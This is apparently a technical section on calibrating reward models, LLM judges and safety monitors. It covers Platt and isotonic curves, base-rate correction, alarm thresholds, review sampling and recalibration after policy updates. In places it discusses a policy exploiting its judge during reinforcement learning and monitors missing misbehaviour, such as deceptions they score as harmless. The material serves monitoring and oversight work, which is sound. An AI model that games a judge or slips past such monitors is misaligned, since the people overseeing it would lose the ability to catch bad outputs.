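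Combining labels from several sources can hide a failure on one of them. In *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022) fitted one temperature to photographs with 76 kinds and degrees of damage. The classifier then looked well calibrated overall, but not on individual kinds of damage. Predicting a separate temperature for each image from its features worked better. On microscope images from new experiments, this reduced one classifier's ECE from 13.8% to 5.3%. A developer with several products should check calibration on each one.

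### When the right score depends on the policy

Some reward models score partial solutions to mathematics problems, and developers read the score as the probability that the finished answer will be correct. Park and colleagues found that these scores were often too high, especially for weaker policies and harder problems. They point out that the probability depends on which policy continues the solution, and the reward model's input doesn't include that information. If a strong policy would finish a half-solved problem correctly 80% of the time and a weak one only 20% of the time, a single score can't be right for both.

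To correct the scores, Park and colleagues have the policy generate several continuations of each partial solution and count how many reach the correct answer. They then retrain the last layer of the reward model to predict quantiles of this success rate, such as the 10%, 50% and 90% points. For the 10% point, the training loss is nine times as large for a prediction that is too high as for one that is too low by the same amount, which makes the prediction a cautious estimate. They report a smaller calibration error than the methods they compared it with, and they call temperature scaling inadequate for this purpose.

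A cautious estimate is useful for deciding how many solutions to sample. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

rounded up. If the reward model gives a p of 0.5, the developer will sample five solutions. If the true p is 0.2, those five contain a correct answer only 67% of the time, and the developer needed 14.

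This approach works where an answer key can check thousands of continuations. For most other outputs, the labels have to come from people or a stronger model.

### Calibration during reinforcement learning

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) most directly tests whether calibration holds when the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor, who work at FuturixAI, tested the company's own judge, a 26-billion-parameter model that returns a probability that an answer is correct. They fitted a Platt curve on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models gave to mathematics problems. The fitted parameters were a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, so a raw score of 0.9 became 0.85 and one of 0.5 became 0.36. They then froze the curve and used the calibrated scores as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B.

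For comparison, they trained a second policy against a softmax judge. This was the language model on which FuturixAI had built its own judge, and its score came from the probabilities it gave to the options "correct" and "incorrect". Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated it on the same 1,024 answers. An answer key recorded which of the policies' answers were really correct:

| Measured on 25,600 answers per policy | FuturixAI's judge | Softmax judge |
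|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus true accuracy | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |

Both judges' average scores were below the policy's true accuracy, and the gap didn't grow during training. A policy exploiting its judge would have pushed the average score above its true accuracy. Calibration on other models' answers can therefore carry over to a new policy, at least for a while.

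The result was different when Agnihotri and Kapoor trained another policy only on hard problems, the 1,758 that the starting model solved in at most three of eight attempts. FuturixAI's judge gave this policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. They suggest refitting the curve on about 100 labelled answers to hard problems, but didn't test this.

The curve fitted on 1,024 mathematics labels lowered the expected calibration error of FuturixAI's judge on code only from 0.162 to 0.142, while using 100 labelled code answers lowered it to 0.090. For the softmax judge, the curve fitted with the same method and the same mathematics labels made calibration worse on all four of the other tasks tested.

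Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. Accuracy on a standard test rose from 72.2% to 76.8% with FuturixAI's judge and to 75.5% with the softmax judge, and the 1.3-point gap between the two judges could easily be due to chance. Training compared each answer's score with the average for eight answers to the same problem, so an error that raised all eight scores equally had no effect. The experiment also had only one small policy, one run per reward and 100 training steps. The judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and a stronger policy, or one trained for longer, might have learned to exploit the judge's errors.

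A developer can refit the curve between stages of training instead of freezing it. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model writes proposals and a learned model predicts how much each would gain. Between stages of reinforcement learning, the researchers carry out some of the current policy's highest-rated proposals and add the real results to the records in the predictor's prompt. The predictor needs no retraining, and its scores stay fixed within each stage. The added work depends only on how many proposals the researchers carry out.

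Before refitting anything, a developer can check whether the old curve still works. Landesberg and Narayan fit an isotonic curve on answers from one policy, then label a small sample from each new policy and calculate

average of (true label − calibrated score)

If the result is close to zero, they keep the curve. Otherwise they refit it or decline to estimate that policy's quality. In a test on 4,961 chatbot prompts, with GPT-5's labels treated as true, three new policies passed. A fourth, which was told to be unhelpful, failed with an average of −0.31.

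If the individual differences have a standard deviation of 0.3, fewer than ten labels are enough to detect a difference that large, but detecting an average of −0.05 takes about 280. The check can also miss errors that cancel out, such as scores that are too high for long answers and too low for short ones. None of these policies had trained against the judge, so the check has not yet been tested on the kind of shift that reinforcement learning produces.

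### Correcting for the base rate

Monitors often need a much larger correction because misbehaviour is far rarer in use than in their training data. If a monitor catches 95% of bad outputs and flags 1% of harmless ones, 99% of its alarms are correct when half of all outputs are bad, but only 8.7% are correct when one output in 1,000 is bad.

If the monitor's scores were calibrated on balanced data, a developer can correct them with one subtraction:

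new log odds = old log odds + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate)

If the base rate changes from one in two to one in 1,000, the correction subtracts about 6.9 from the log odds. A score of 0.99 becomes 0.09, and a score of 0.999 becomes 0.5. The correction is the same as a Platt curve with a = 1 and b = −6.9, except that the developer calculates b instead of fitting it.

The correction assumes that only the proportions of bad and harmless outputs have changed, not what either group looks like. Staged examples usually break this assumption. If real deceptions look less suspicious than staged ones, or real users ask more borderline questions, the corrected scores will still be wrong.

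Agnihotri and Kapoor's results show that a change in base rate can be only part of the problem. In their calibration data, 36% of the answers were correct. The policy did much better than that on ordinary problems, where the judge's scores were too low, and worse on hard problems, where they were too high. A change in base rate would produce this pattern, but it would not by itself have lowered the AUROC, which was 0.89 on hard problems compared with 0.956. Subtracting 1.0 from the log odds, which corrects for a change from 36% to 17%, would therefore have only partly fixed the scores.

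Afrin and Shihab tested an automatic version that estimates the new base rate from unlabelled scores. It worked on simulated data in which they changed only the base rate. On real task changes, it raised the average Brier score by 0.023 compared with the original scores and did harm in 49% of cases, more than any other method they tried.

### Choosing a threshold

The base-rate correction doesn't change which outputs score highest, so an operator who only wants to review the most suspicious ones can skip it. It matters when the threshold depends on costs. If checking an alarm costs $5 and missing a bad output costs $1,000, a check is worthwhile when the probability that the output is bad exceeds 0.005. That is the threshold on a calibrated score, and the equivalent threshold on the uncorrected score from balanced data is 0.83. An operator who used 0.5 on the calibrated score would miss nearly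 every output worth checking.

Few operators can put a price on a miss, so the number of alarms that reviewers can handle often decides the threshold. A practical procedure uses recent traffic:

1. Score all recent outputs from each product, in the unit that reviewers will see, such as a whole conversation.
2. Set the threshold so that the number of alarms matches what reviewers can check.
3. Label the alarms to find out what share are right.
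4. Label a random sample of outputs below the threshold to estimate how many bad ones the monitor misses.
5. Repeat the procedure on a schedule, and after every change to the policy, the monitor or the product.

The second step, setting the threshold, needs no labels. If reviewers can check 200 of 100,000 outputs a day, the threshold is the score that the top 0.2% exceed. It should come from as much traffic as possible, because in a sample of 10,000 outputs only 20 would lie above it, and the daily number of alarms could be anywhere from about 120 to 300.

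For the fourth step, it makes sense to sample most heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. The invented figures below are for one day's traffic:

| Group | Outputs | Labelled | Bad outputs found | Estimated bad outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 200 | 200 | 60 | 60 |
| Just below it | 2,000 | 400 | 4 | 20 |
| All the rest | 97,800 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

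The best estimate is that the monitor catches 60 of 80 bad outputs, or 75%. But finding no bad outputs in a sample of 400 from the lowest scores is compatible with a rate of up to 0.75%. At that rate, there would be as many as 730 bad outputs among the lowest scores, and the monitor would catch 7% of all bad outputs. Labels near the threshold help the operator decide whether to move it, but they can't rule out a kind of misbehaviour that the monitor scores as harmless. The operator also needs separate test cases and other ways of finding incidents.

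The developer can use the same labels to fit a calibration curve. Sampling some scores more heavily than others doesn't distort the share of bad outputs at each score, for the same reason that best-of-n sampling doesn't. But to calculate an overall rate, the developer has to weight each group by its size, as in the table.

Reviewers' results also help explain a sudden change in the number of alarms. If alarms double and reviewers confirm the same share of them, there are probably more bad outputs. If that share halves, the extra alarms are mostly false and probably come from a new kind of harmless traffic.

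### Refitting after an update

An update to the policy can shift a monitor's scores even if the policy behaves as well as before. Probes are especially at risk because they read the policy's activations. Suppose an update raises the log odds of every score by 1. A monitor with a threshold of 0.95 will then flag outputs that would have scored as low as 0.87 before the update.

A developer can find such a shift before launch by running the new version on recent prompts and comparing its scores with the old version's. Because almost all the outputs are harmless, the developer can reset the threshold to give the intended number of alarms without labelling any of them, but recalibrating the scores requires new labels. While there are few new labels, it is safer to fit one parameter instead of two, or to keep the old labels at reduced weight.

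The threshold has to change whenever the calibration curve does. In the worked Platt fit, a score of 0.5 became 0.27, so an operator who wants to flag the same outputs as before has to lower a threshold of 0.5 to 0.27. When Afrin and Shihab recalibrated the judges on other tasks but still accepted answers that scored at least 0.5, the share of answers accepted fell from 74% to 37%, and the average cost of the decisions rose.

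The developer can also use the labels from an update to check whether recalibration is enough. If the AUROC is about the same, the monitor still ranks outputs as well as it did, and a new curve and threshold can restore its performance. If the AUROC has dropped, no threshold will give the old combination of catch rate and false alarm rate, and the developer has to retrain the monitor.
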